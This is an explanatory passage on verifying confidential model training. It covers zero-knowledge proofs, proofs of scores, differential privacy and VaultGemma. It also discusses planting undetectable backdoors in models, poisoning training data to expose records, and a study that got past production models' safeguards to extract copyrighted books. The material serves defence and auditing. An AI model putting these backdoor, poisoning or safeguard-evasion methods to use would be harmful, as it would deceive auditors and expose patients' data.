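This kind of proof convinces only the auditor who holds the 7. A hospital has no reason to believe the auditor's record of the exchange, because anyone who knows the 7 can invent tags that fit. Melissaris and colleagues suggest replacing this part of ZKBoost with a proof that anyone could check, though it would take longer to produce.

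### From one step to a whole run

For a language model with a billion weights, one training step on a million tokens takes about six quadrillion additions and multiplications. Proving each one separately is infeasible, so most systems combine some of the following techniques.

Proofs work with whole numbers, while weights usually have decimals, so the trainer uses fixed-point arithmetic, which scales every number by a fixed amount. If that amount is 1,000, then 1.234 becomes 1,234 and 2.5 becomes 2,500. Their product, 3,085,000, is scaled by a million instead of 1,000, so the trainer has to divide it by 1,000 to get 3,085, which stands for 3.085. The trainer has to do this after every multiplication. Garg and colleagues explain that these divisions account for much of the computation, because proof systems are built for addition and multiplication.

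It can also let a cheating trainer pass. Suppose the proof keeps only each number's remainder after dividing by 101, and the trainer must show that 17 divided by 5 is 3, remainder 2. The auditor might check that the quotient times 5, plus the remainder, is 17, and that the remainder is less than 5. But 118 also counts as 17, because 118 − 101 = 17. The trainer could therefore claim a quotient of 23 and a remainder of 3, since 23 × 5 + 3 = 118. ZKBoost prevents this by limiting the size of the quotient too. Melissaris and colleagues found similar gaps in earlier systems. In their setting, a trainer could use such a gap to put an inferior question into a decision tree and still pass.

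**Sumcheck.** This technique lets the auditor check a sum of a million hidden numbers in 20 short exchanges. Suppose the trainer claims that these four numbers add up to 17:

| | Column 0 | Column 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 0 | 3 | 5 |
| Row 1 | 2 | 7 |

The trainer sends the row totals, 8 and 9, and the auditor checks that they add up to 17. To test the totals themselves, the auditor picks a random number, say 4, and asks about an imaginary row 4 that continues the pattern in each column. Column 0 falls by 1 per row and reaches −1, while column 1 rises by 2 per row and reaches 13. The row totals rise by 1 per row, so row 4 should add up to 12, and it does. The auditor then picks an imaginary column, say 3. Row 4 rises by 14 per column, so its entry in column 3 should be 41. The trainer uses its commitment to the original four numbers to prove that this entry is correct.

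If the trainer had falsely claimed a total of 18, it might have sent row totals of 8 and 10. Row 4 would then have to add up to 16, so the trainer would also have to lie about that row, and finally about an entry that its commitment determines. The trainer avoids detection only if the auditor picks a row where the false pattern agrees with the true one. In this example that is row 0, which a real auditor is very unlikely to pick because it chooses from an enormous range.

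Most of a neural network's computation is multiplying large tables of numbers. Each entry in the result is a sum of products, so the auditor can check the whole table this way.

**Lookup tables.** Some functions are neither sums nor products. Many networks replace negative numbers with zero, for example. The two sides agree on a public table of inputs and correct outputs, and the trainer proves that every pair it used is in the table. Suppose the table contains (−1, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2). Adding ten times the output to the input turns these pairs into −1, 11 and 22. If the model used (−1, 0) twice and (2, 2) once, then

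1/(b − 1) + 1/(b − 1) + 1/(b + 22) = 2/(b − 1) + 0/(b + 11) + 1/(b + 22)

The left side has one fraction for each use. The right side has one for each row of the table, and its numerator is the number of times that row is used. A false pair such as (−1, 2) becomes 19, and no row of the table gives a matching fraction. After the trainer has committed to its pairs, the auditor chooses b and the multiplier (ten in this example) at random. The auditor then uses sumcheck to confirm that the two sides are equal.

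**Recursive proofs.** A run of 10,000 steps would normally produce 10,000 proofs. With recursion, each step's proof also shows that the previous step's proof was valid, so the auditor has to check only the last one. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* describes a system that combines the proofs for single steps into one proof for each pass through the data, then combines those into one for the whole run. Recursion saves time for the auditor but not for the trainer, who still has to prove every step and also has to prove that it checked the earlier proofs.

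### What existing systems can prove

Garg and colleagues proved that a logistic-regression model was trained correctly on 262,144 records with 1,024 numbers each. They used short proofs for the additions and multiplications. For the divisions, the trainer simulates a multi-party computation between imaginary participants and commits to what each of them saw. The auditor then picks a few participants at random and checks that they behaved correctly. Training took about a second, and the proof took 518 seconds. Checks on the data took another 3,690 seconds, but the trainer could reuse them for another model.

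ZKBoost avoids repeating the training by running the records through the finished decision trees and checking that every question in every tree was the best one available. This also lets the trainer prove many trees at once, even though training has to build them one after another. The same shortcut doesn't work for a neural network, because its final weights are just the ones it had when training stopped. The proofs are also large, with the two sides exchanging 52 to 154 gigabytes for a set of 100 trees.

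Kaizen (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) and ZKAudit (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) both prove complete training steps for neural networks. In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) collected the overheads of both from the original papers. *Falafel* (Bontekoe, Bootsma and colleagues, 2026) proves federated learning, including both the suppliers' training and the central server's combination of their updates.

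| System | Model | Weights | Time to prove | Data sent to the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues | Logistic regression | About 1,000 | 70 minutes for the run | Under 350 MB |
| ZKBoost | 100 decision trees | Not a neural network | 19 to 53 minutes for the run, on a fast network | 52 to 154 GB, in both directions |
| Falafel | LeNet, a small image network | About 60,000 in the usual version | 150 seconds per round | 70 kB |
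| ZKAudit | MobileNet v2, an image network | 3.5 million | 328 seconds per step | 9 kB |
| Kaizen | VGG-11, an image network | 10.1 million | 882 seconds per step | 1.63 MB |
| *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* | Language model with LoRA | Only the added LoRA weights change | 17 to 31 seconds per step | 4 to 6 MB for the run |

The researchers used different hardware, so the table is only a rough comparison, but the time per step is the obstacle. At 882 seconds per step, Kaizen would need 102 days to prove 10,000 steps. If a model the size of VGG-11 read our 1,048,576 letters in batches of 16, a single pass would take 65,536 steps, and proving them would take almost two years. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* estimates that proving 150 passes of VGG-11's training step by step would take 118,671 hours, or about thirteen and a half years. A language model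 with a billion weights is about a hundred times as large as VGG-11.

Fine-tuning with LoRA looks more promising, because so few weights change. VeriLoRA, a 2025 system, covers the complete LoRA step, and its designers tested it on language models with up to 13 billion weights. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, also from 2025, reports proving times of 16.8 to 31.2 seconds per step on 2,048 tokens. If each clinic letter has about 700 tokens, a step could cover three letters, so one machine would need two to four months to prove a pass through all the letters. More machines could share the work, since the trainer knows the result of every step before it starts proving.

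These figures need independent confirmation. The paper's survey of earlier research strays into unrelated topics such as Wi-Fi gesture recognition and keystroke eavesdropping, which makes the paper less credible. A proof of fine-tuning also starts from a public model that somebody else trained. If that model has a backdoor, the proof will still be valid, and the backdoor will probably remain after fine-tuning.

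### Proving a score instead

Liang and colleagues avoid the cost of proving each step by leaving the training out. Their system, zkLLMPoT, proves how well a committed model does on questions that the auditor chooses later:

1. The auditor decides how to score the model and which scores are acceptable.
2. The trainer commits to the weights.
3. The auditor chooses some texts and sends them to the trainer.
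4. The trainer runs the model on the texts, calculates the score, and proves that the committed weights give that score.

This order prevents the trainer from preparing the model for the test. The score could be the average error in predicting the next token, or the difference in error between two groups of patients. Liang and colleagues cite published results in which fine-tuning on biomedical text lowered a model's error on unseen biomedical text from 1.32 to 0.99. An auditor who required a score below 1.1 could tell the fine-tuned model from the original. The same fine-tuning raised the error on ordinary text from 1.19 to 1.63, so the auditor might want to test the model on ordinary text too.

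Liang and colleagues report proving times of 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and a text of 512 tokens. The auditor checks the proof in less than half a second. Committing to the weights takes another two to three and a half minutes, but the trainer does this only once. For a model with 13 billion weights, the reported proving time is 131 seconds.

The reported speed is an estimate, because nobody timed a complete proof. Liang and colleagues timed each kind of operation separately, using made-up numbers in tables of the right size, and added up the times according to how often each model uses each operation. They estimated some of those times from measurements at other sizes. The figures apply only when nobody else is using the GPU, and the researchers saw slowdowns of up to 70 times on a shared one. Even at the reported speed, testing a model on 1,000 letters would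 take 11 to 16 hours if each letter needed its own proof.

zkLLMPoT doesn't prove that any training took place, although its name ends in the usual abbreviation for "proof of training". A trainer could steal a model, or train one on pirated textbooks, and still prove an excellent score. The proof also concerns a copy of the weights that the trainer has rounded to whole numbers, so somebody still has to establish that this copy behaves like the model customers will use.

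The score can also leak information. Liang and colleagues suggest treating a very low error on a text as a sign that the model has memorised it, but an auditor who guessed the wording of a patient's letter could use the same test to find out whether the letter was in the dataset. The trainer should therefore insist on scores averaged over many texts and limit how many tests the auditor may run.

*Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* proposes a different measurement. The trainer nudges the weights several times in directions that make the model worse on small batches of training data, and records how much the error rises after each nudge. A large rise means the model is fragile, which earlier research links to overfitting and backdoors. The zero-knowledge proof for VGG-11 took 89 minutes instead of the estimated thirteen and a half years. In the researchers'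 tests, the measurement flagged backdoored models that had passed ordinary accuracy tests. But their mathematical analysis covers only some kinds of tampering, and a trainer who knows about the test might be able to build a backdoor that isn't fragile.

### Why good scores do not rule out a backdoor

If a backdoor's trigger is a string of eight random letters, there are about 209 billion possibilities. An auditor is unlikely to guess the right one, but could try them all with enough computers. Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that a dishonest trainer can make even an exhaustive search infeasible.

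Their theorem assumes that secure digital signatures exist, which nearly all cryptographers believe. It applies to any classifier, which is a model that sorts inputs into categories. A dishonest trainer can turn the classifier into a backdoored version, such that:

- nobody who can only ask the model questions, with any realistic amount of computing, has more than a negligible chance of finding even one input on which the two versions differ
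- anyone with the trainer's secret key can make a small change to an input and get the answer they want

The backdoored model checks whether certain fine details of the input, such as the last digits of a picture's brightness values, form a valid signature of the rest of the input. If they do, the model gives the wrong answer, and otherwise it behaves like the original. An auditor would have to forge a signature to find an input that sets off the backdoor.

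An auditor using zkLLMPoT has less information than the theorem assumes, because it sees only scores and not the individual answers. If the committed model contained such a backdoor, its score on the auditor's questions would almost certainly be the same as a clean model's, even if the auditor asked a million more questions.

Somebody who could read the weights might notice the part that checks signatures, so the same paper has another theorem about a trainer who hands over all the weights and training data. It covers a simpler type of model, based on random Fourier features, that multiplies its inputs by a table of random numbers and trains only the layer after that. The trainer uses clean data and follows the training procedure exactly, but draws the random numbers so that they contain a secret pattern. Under the theorem, nobody with realistic computing power can use the weights and data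 to tell this model from a clean one. The proof assumes that continuous learning with errors, a problem related to the lattice problems behind some post-quantum cryptography, is too hard to solve.

A proof of training therefore has to cover the seed. If the trainer can supply any random-looking numbers, it can prove every training step honestly and still put a backdoor in the model. As with replay, the auditor can prevent this by helping to choose the seed.

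Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues (2024) later extended the attack to general neural networks, provided the trainer can scramble the network with a powerful but still impractical form of cryptography. Draguns, Gritsevskiy and colleagues (2024) built cryptographic calculations by hand into the weights of a language model, so that testers could not find the trigger even if they had the weights.

Goldwasser, Shafer, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan (2024) showed that a defender can sometimes remove a backdoor without detecting it. Their method requires the task to have a simple mathematical form, which nobody has shown for summarising clinic letters. Christiano, Hilton, Lecomte and Xu (2024) studied whether a defender can recognise a trigger when it arrives, if the attacker had to use a randomly chosen one. They found that a defender can do this for simple enough families of functions, but that under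 standard kinds of cryptographic assumption no efficient defence works for programs in general.

The theorems describe a trainer who designs a backdoor with great care, so other backdoors may still be detectable. A supplier who slips 250 letters into the data has much less control and would probably produce a cruder backdoor, triggered by a fixed phrase. An auditor with access to the letters or the weights might well find it, but good scores alone are little evidence of whether a backdoor exists.

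### When a proof of training helps

A proof of training and a proof of a score expose different things. In the invented example, they would work out roughly as follows.

| What happened | Proof of training | Proof of a score |
|---|---|---|
| The host edited the weights during the last hour | Exposes it | Exposes it only if the score suffers |
| The trainer added 10,000 letters it hadn't declared | Exposes it | Probably misses it |
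| The trainer built a signature-checking backdoor into the weights by hand | Exposes it | Misses it |
| A supplier planted 250 poisoned letters before the commitment | Misses it | Probably misses it |
| The trainer serves customers a different model | Misses it | Misses it |

The trainer can fix the last problem by also proving that each answer came from the committed model. The poisoned letters are a harder problem because they are in D, and W is the correct result of training on D.

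Researchers in this field generally rely on someone else to ensure that the training data can be trusted. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* points out that research on proofs of training assumes an authenticated dataset, and it excludes attacks in which the provider freely chooses or forges the data. Falafel relies on a trusted auditor to confirm where the inputs came from. Bontekoe and colleagues can then offer a check that covers the process from the dataset to the final model, but it does not detect poisoned data.

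A proof can still support an investigation. Garg and colleagues point out that an auditor can then ask questions about the committed data, such as whether they contain a particular record. Suppose somebody later discovers the trigger, but a search of the committed letters doesn't find it. Without a proof of training, that result would mean little, because the model might have learned the trigger from other data. With a proof, the auditor would at least know that the model was trained only on those letters.

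Garg and colleagues also suggested other uses. A lender accused of unfair decisions could prove that it followed the required safeguards, and a developer accused of copying a rival's model could prove that it trained its own. In such cases the dispute is about what the trainer did, so a proof can settle much of it. Our hospital is worried about what nine suppliers did, so it should probably spend its money on inspecting letters first. If it also wants evidence about the training, sampled proofs would cost less than proving every step.

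### What fails if the mathematics breaks

Every proof described here relies on some mathematical problem being too hard to solve. If somebody solves it, secrecy and integrity don't necessarily fail together.

zkLLMPoT uses Pedersen commitments. To commit to a value m, the trainer picks a random number r and publishes

C = mG + rH

where G and H are public points on an elliptic curve. Adding G to itself some number of times gives H, but nobody is supposed to know how many. Suppose the trainer commits to 4 with the random number 3, so C = 4G + 3H. If the trainer discovers that H = 5G, then C = 19G, which is also 9G + 2H. It can now claim that the commitment contained a 9 all along.

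The commitment is no longer binding, but it still hides the 4. Every possible value has some random number that gives the same C, so even someone who knows that H = 5G can't tell whether the trainer committed to 4, 9 or anything else.

A large enough quantum computer could find such relationships with a method Peter Shor published in 1994, but none exists yet. If one were built, a dishonest trainer could use it to forge new zkLLMPoT proofs, but nobody could use it to read the weights hidden in old Pedersen commitments. A proof from 2026 would still be good evidence in 2040 if the auditor could be sure of its date. A timestamp might not establish the date, because the timestamping service's signature may depend on the same kind of mathematics, so a root printed in a newspaper at the time would be safer.

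Garg and colleagues use hash functions and no elliptic curves. A quantum computer would speed up the search for two files with the same SHA-256 hash, but the best known methods would still need an impractical amount of computing. The Merkle roots and salted letters in our example therefore don't depend on the problems that Shor's method solves, but a mathematical discovery about SHA-256 could let a supplier swap one letter for another without changing the root.

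Ordinary signatures and encryption are more exposed to quantum computers. If the suppliers signed their roots with RSA or elliptic curves, a quantum computer could forge their signatures. Intel and AMD processors also sign attestations with elliptic curves, so a host with a quantum computer could forge those too. And if the suppliers sent their letters over a connection whose keys relied on the same mathematics, anyone who had stored the traffic could use a quantum computer to read the letters.

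### The warnings of late 2026

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced that an unreleased version of its Claude model had found a new approach to some of the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two post-quantum standards for exchanging keys and signing. According to The Free Press Journal's *AI Fear*, the company said this was not a practical break but left it somewhat less confident in the mathematics over the long run. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* describes the result as a theoretical attack that needs a quantum computer.

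Two days later the National Security Agency, the cyber-security agency CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director confirmed in a joint statement that several AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. They added that these "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The agencies did not name the affected systems (The Paypers, *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*). Outside experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption (Geller, 2026, *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*).

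On the same day, the NSA separately urged owners, operators and vendors of national security systems, such as classified and military networks, to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* quotes its warning that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to read later. Engadget's *Tech giants advise shift to new encryption methods over impending AI threat* reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle said they "strongly support" the government's guidance.

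Officials urged organisations to hurry but did not say that anyone had broken their encryption. Press accounts of the deadlines disagree. Ars Technica's *White House drastically shortens deadline for dropping quantum-vulnerable crypto* (2026) reports that a June executive order gives the government's most important systems until the end of 2030 to replace their key exchange and until the end of 2031 to replace their signatures. The Free Press Journal writes that the order moved the federal deadline from 2035 to 2030, while Engadget gives 2035 for agencies in general and earlier dates for important systems.

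The part of the NSA's advice most relevant to confidential training concerns hardware. The Block's *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's lattice research* (2026) quotes the agency's warning that the algorithms in firmware signatures and hardware roots of trust may be difficult to update during a device's lifetime. A hardware root of trust is the part of a machine that every later security check relies on, and an enclave's attestation starts there. A host may therefore have to replace a processor, rather than just update software, to get a new signing algorithm.

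Anthropic's result is a poor reason to wait for something better than ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Daniele Micciancio, a cryptographer at the University of California, San Diego, told Fortune that companies that stopped migrating would be left with older methods such as RSA, which a quantum computer could break with far fewer resources. Vinod Vaikuntanathan, who also worked on the backdoor theorems, recommended combining several systems so that an attacker would have to break all of them.

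The nine suppliers could follow that advice with little extra work. Each could sign its Merkle root twice, once with an elliptic curve method and once with a post-quantum one, and the auditor would accept the root only if both signatures were valid. They could protect the letters in transit with two key exchanges in the same way. The developer should also have its old roots timestamped again with the new signatures while the old signatures are still trustworthy.

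## Releasing a model without releasing its data

How much a finished model's answers reveal about the clinic letters depends on what the model has memorised, what the person asking already knows, and whether the developer limited each letter's influence during training.

### Extracting text word for word

A language model can memorise a text that appears often enough in its training data, and reproduce the rest when given the beginning. In 2025 Cooper and colleagues got Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, to reproduce almost all of the first Harry Potter book from a short opening passage. They had the weights, so they could see the probability of every possible next word and set the rule for choosing among them.

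Customers of a commercial service can't do this, and developers also train their models to refuse requests for copyrighted text. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. They gave each model the first sentence or two of a book, asked it to continue, and then kept asking for more. They counted only near-exact passages of at least 100 words. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied with the opening request. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1, the researchers first had to get past the safeguards. The results for the first Harry Potter book were:

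| Model | Share of the book recovered | Longest passage, in words | Cost of the continuation requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 | $1.37 |

The settings differed between models, so these results can't be used to rank them. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, but it may still have memorised the rest. The researchers tried thirteen books, and most attempts recovered 10 per cent or less. As a check, they also tried a novel published after the models' training ended, and none of the four models could continue it.

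A model is much less likely to memorise clinic letters than Harry Potter, which exists in many copies online. *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model* (Diwan, Wang and Alabi, 2026) cites earlier research showing that models almost never memorise a passage that occurs only once. But a clinic may paste the same paragraph of medical history into all forty of a patient's letters. A program that removes duplicate letters won't remove these repeated paragraphs, so the developer should look for them too.

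### Testing whether a record was in the training data

An attacker who already has a letter, or can guess what it says, may only want to know whether the model was trained on it. If all the training letters come from HIV clinics, confirming that a patient's letter was among them reveals the patient's diagnosis. This attack is called membership inference, and like the auditor's memorisation test, it checks whether the model predicts the text unusually well. In the strongest versions, the attacker trains "shadow" models, half with the letter and half without, and checks which half the real model resembles.

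A test that is right most of the time can still be nearly useless. Suppose an employer tests 1,000 employees, ten of whom have letters in the dataset. If the test finds half of those ten but also flags 24 per cent of everyone else, it will produce five correct names and about 238 wrong ones. If the false alarm rate were 0.05 per cent, there would probably be at most one wrong name. Researchers therefore now report how many members a test finds when false alarms are very rare.

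Researchers disagree about how well these tests work on large language models. Some early benchmarks used old Wikipedia articles as members and articles about recent events as non-members, so a test could score well just by recognising dates. Das, Zhang and Tramèr showed in 2024 that simple programs that never queried the model could beat the published attacks on such benchmarks. Duan and colleagues (2024) drew members and non-members from the same sources and found that most attacks did little better than guessing. Hayes and colleagues (2025) trained many shadow models with up to a billion weights. Their stronger tests worked, but in practical settings they scored below 0.7 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

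So the poor results came partly from weak tests, and a developer can't prove that its model is safe by showing that a test that takes little compute fails. The developer could run a fairer test by keeping a random 1,000 letters out of the training data and checking whether anyone can tell them from 1,000 letters that it used.

Attackers can also try to reconstruct a record. If they know most of a patient's details, they can fill in the missing one with each possible value and see which version the model's output most strongly suggests it was trained on. Attackers who have the weights can sometimes do this knowing much less. In 2022 Haim and colleagues recovered recognisable training pictures from the weights of small image networks, though these were trained on only a few hundred pictures.

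### How poisoned data expose other people's records

A supplier can make all these attacks more effective by poisoning the data it supplies. In the *Truth Serum* experiments, Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues assumed an attacker could add some records before training and query the model afterwards, but could not interfere with the training.

Suppose an attacker wants to know whether somebody else's data include a certain picture of a ship. The attacker adds several copies of the picture labelled "dog" to the training data. A model trained on these copies without the correctly labelled original labels the picture "dog" with almost complete confidence. Training on the original as well lowers that confidence, because its label contradicts the mislabelled copies. In one case, without mislabelled copies, the model's confidence in "ship" was between 99.98 and 100 per cent whether or not it had trained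 on the original. With 16 mislabelled copies, it was at most 2.4 per cent without the original and up to 28.5 per cent with it.

They tested this on 250 pictures, using models trained on about 25,000 pictures each. With false alarms held at 0.1 per cent, eight false copies per target raised the share of members found from 7 to 59 per cent. The pictures that had been safest lost the most protection. Among the 5 per cent hardest to detect, four false copies raised the share found from 0.1 to 43 per cent. The attacker also no longer needed shadow models, which take a lot of computation to train.

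The method worked on other kinds of data too:

- In census-style records, 16 poisoned copies raised the share of women whose sex the attacker could infer from 1 to 30 per cent, again with 0.1 per cent false alarms.
- The researchers hid six-digit secrets in Wikipedia text and trained small versions of GPT-2 on it. The attacker normally needed a median of 9,018 guesses to find a secret. It needed only 230 if it could choose the text before the secret and add that text 64 more times, followed by zeros.
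- An attacker who supplied half of all the pictures and gave them all the same label exposed everyone else's. To find half of the members, it had to accept false alarms of only 3 per cent instead of 24.

A dishonest supplier could use the secret-number attack on the clinic letters. If it knew a rival's template, it could add letters containing the words that come before a patient number, followed by zeros. The poison would help even if the supplier knew only the last eight or so tokens before the number. Training inside an enclave or by multi-party computation wouldn't prevent this, because the supplier follows every rule and the secret leaks through the finished model.

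### Limiting what one record can change

Differential privacy is the main defence with a mathematical guarantee. Suppose D and D′ are two datasets that differ in one record, and A is a training procedure that makes some random choices. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ

S could be the set of models that complete this sentence with this patient's name. If ε is 0.1, adding her letter can raise the probability of getting such a model by at most about 11 per cent, plus δ. If ε is 2, adding it could make such a model up to 7.4 times as likely, plus δ. The δ term allows for rare failures and should be tiny.

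The definition also limits membership tests. When ε is 2, a test with a false alarm rate of 0.1 per cent can find at most about 0.74 per cent of members on average, whereas the picture attack found 59 per cent. This limit holds even if an attacker has poisoned the dataset, because D and D′ can both contain the poison and still differ only in the victim's letter.

### Clipping, noise and keeping count

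The usual method is called DP-SGD, short for differentially private stochastic gradient descent. Ordinary training averages the gradients of the records in a batch, and one unusual record can have a huge gradient. DP-SGD changes each step as follows:

1. Put each record into the batch at random, with a small fixed probability.
2. Calculate each record's gradient separately.
3. If a gradient is longer than a limit C, shrink it to length C without changing its direction.
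4. Add up the gradients, and add random noise to the total for each weight. The noise comes from a bell curve with standard deviation σC, where σ is called the noise multiplier.
5. Divide by the batch size and adjust the weights as usual.

Suppose a model has two weights, C is 5, and a batch of two letters has gradients (9, 12) and (1, −2). The first gradient has length 15, so the trainer shrinks it to (3, 4), which has length 5. The second is already shorter than 5, so it stays the same. Their sum is (4, 2). If the noise is (−2, 3), the total becomes (2, 5) and the average is (1, 2.5). A letter with a gradient a thousand times as long would still have added a vector of length only 5 to the total, and the noise can hide a contribution of that size.

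Each step leaks a little, so the trainer has to keep count. Simply adding up every step's ε is safe but exaggerates the leak. A common alternative, Rényi accounting, measures the leak at many sensitivity levels α, adds up the steps at each level, and converts the totals to a single figure:

ε = min over α > 1 of (total leak at α + ln(1/δ)/(α − 1))

If a record takes part in 100 steps with σ = 50, its total leak at α is 100α/(2 × 50²), or 0.02α. For δ = 10⁻⁶, the best α is about 27, which gives ε ≈ 1.07. Calculating ε for each step and adding the results would give about 12. Picking batches at random reduces the true ε further, since most records are absent from most steps.

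### VaultGemma

In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a language model with one billion weights. Google Research's *VaultGemma* announcement called it the largest open model trained from scratch with differential privacy. *VaultGemma* (2025), the technical report, gives the settings:

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Training data | 13 trillion tokens, mostly English web text, code and science articles |
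| Unit of protection | One sequence of 1,024 tokens |
| Steps | 100,000 |
| Batch size | About 518,000 sequences |
| Noise multiplier | 0.614 |
| Guarantee | ε ≤ 2.0, δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Hardware | 2,048 of Google's TPU processors |

The large batch keeps the noise small compared with the data's contribution. Each of the billion weights gets its own noise, and together the noise added to the total is about 19,400 times as long as the clipping limit. Dividing by the batch size of 518,000 reduces it to about 4 per cent of the limit. With a batch of 1,000, it would be 19 times the limit, and the model would learn almost nothing. With these settings, VaultGemma read about 53 trillion tokens, or four passes through its data, which is a lot of computing for such a small model.

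It is also much less capable than Gemma 3 1B, an ordinary Google model of the same size. The table compares both with GPT-2, from 2019. The last row, from *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026), gives the average factual accuracy of text the models wrote about science.

| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 (1.5 billion weights) |
|---|---|---|---|
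| Easy school science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Choosing how a passage continues (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |
| Factual accuracy on science | 39.5 | 50.4 | 39.1 |

Google's team compares VaultGemma to ordinary models from about five years earlier, which seems fair or slightly generous. VaultGemma uses an older design and training recipe than Gemma 3, so privacy explains only part of the performance gap between them.

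Google gave VaultGemma the first 50 tokens of about a million training passages, and it completed none of them from memory. Diwan and colleagues thought this test too easy, because a random sample contains few of the passages that models usually memorise. They chose about 14,500 passages that occur at least five times in the Pile, a public text collection. VaultGemma completed 7.6 per cent of them exactly, compared with 10.7 per cent for Llama 3.2 1B and 10.9 per cent for Gemma 2 2B, which is twice VaultGemma's size. With five attempts per passage, VaultGemma's figure rose to 9.8 per cent. In one case it completed a hash, which cannot be done by guessing.

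Both results are consistent with the guarantee, which covers one sequence at a time. VaultGemma's data could include the same document up to seven times, and each copy counted as a separate record. At ε = 2, the guarantee allows seven copies to make an outcome up to 1.2 million times as likely, which is almost no limit. For the clinic letters, the developer would do better to treat all of a patient's letters as one record, although this requires more noise or more patients.

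VaultGemma may still be the largest model trained from scratch this way. *JAX-Privacy* (2026), a paper on Google's software for private training, reports that the company has fine-tuned models with several billion weights but names only VaultGemma as privately pretrained. *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* (Sinha, 2026) still used it as the example in June. Private fine-tuning is probably the better choice for our developer, who could start from a capable public model and protect only the letters, since the rest of what the model learned was already public.

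### What the limit does to 250 poisoned letters

Poison works by changing the model, so a limit on how much each record can change the model also restrains poison. To get from the clean dataset to one with 250 poisoned letters, replace one letter at a time. Each replacement multiplies the probability of any result by at most e^ε and then adds δ. After k replacements,

Pr[A(D_poisoned) ∈ S] ≤ e^(kε) · Pr[A(D_clean) ∈ S] + δ · (e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1)

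The δ term grows so fast because later replacements multiply the δs added by earlier ones. With k = 250 and ε = 0.01, the probability can rise by a factor of at most e^2.5, or about 12, plus about 1,113δ. Suppose clean training had a one-in-a-million chance of producing a model with the attacker's backdoor, and δ is 10⁻¹². The limits are then:

| ε | Most that one letter can multiply the chance | Most that 250 can | Highest possible chance of the backdoor |
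|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.001 | 1.28 | 1.3 in a million |
| 0.01 | 1.01 | 12 | 12 in a million |
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 72 billion | No useful limit |
| 1 | 2.7 | About 4 × 10¹⁰⁸ | No useful limit |

At ε = 0.01 this would be an excellent defence, even if nobody found the poison. But VaultGemma lost much of its quality at ε = 2, which is 200 times as large, so a useful language model with ε = 0.01 looks infeasible for now. The limit also weakens quickly as the attacker adds records. With 1,000 poisoned letters at ε = 0.01, the factor is about 22,000.

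These are worst cases, and clipping and noise may well hinder actual poisoning attacks even when ε is too large for the formula to give a useful bound. The developer would have to test that for each attack, and a later attack might still be more effective than the ones tested.

Protecting against a whole supplier is harder still. The developer could treat each supplier's 116,500 letters as a single record, so that one dishonest supplier could change the probability of any training outcome by at most a factor of e^ε, if δ is negligible. But with nine suppliers and ε = 0.01, all the letters together could change it by at most a factor of e^0.09, or about 9 per cent, so the developer would get nearly the same model by training on no data.

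The secrecy guarantee holds up much better, because it depends on ε and not on 250ε.

### Proving that the trainer added the noise

A trainer has good reason to cheat, because a model trained with less noise works better and nobody can see the difference in the finished weights. The trainer could leave the noise out, or draw it many times and keep the smallest draw. Two systems let the trainer prove in zero knowledge that it did neither.

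Confidential-DPproof (Shamsabadi, Tan and colleagues, 2024) lets a trainer prove to an auditor that it selected the batches, clipped the gradients and added the noise as declared. The auditor helps to choose the random seed, so the trainer can't pick favourable noise. The proof uses secret tags like those in the hospital-stay example, so it convinces only the auditor who took part. The researchers trained an image classifier with 91 per cent accuracy and a certified ε of 0.55, which took about 100 hours.

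In *VeriDP* (2026), Abdolmaleki, Asadi and colleagues prove each training step separately and fold the proofs into one that anyone can check. The trainer commits to its data with a Merkle root and generates the noise inside the proof. For 20 batches, the proof took 53 seconds for a network with about 100,000 weights and 86 minutes for ResNet-18, which has 11 million. The final proof was about 4 kilobytes, and checking it took 5 milliseconds or less. With ResNet-18, the trainer needed about 8.3 seconds per picture on one processor core. At that rate, a pass through 1,048,576 letters would take 100 days. If the time keeps growing in proportion to the number of weights, a language model with a billion weights would need about 25 years for the same pass.

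VeriDP also proves less than its designers claim. The trainer alone chooses the secret number behind the seed, so it could try thousands before committing to one, though the designers argue that it can't look for a better one afterwards. They suggest adding public randomness as an extra precaution, and an auditor should insist on it. The calculation of ε depends on the trainer picking the batches at random, but no step in the proof shows that it did. The previous weights are also public inputs, so a developer that wants to keep its weights secret would have to change the protocol.

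### Copying a model through its answers

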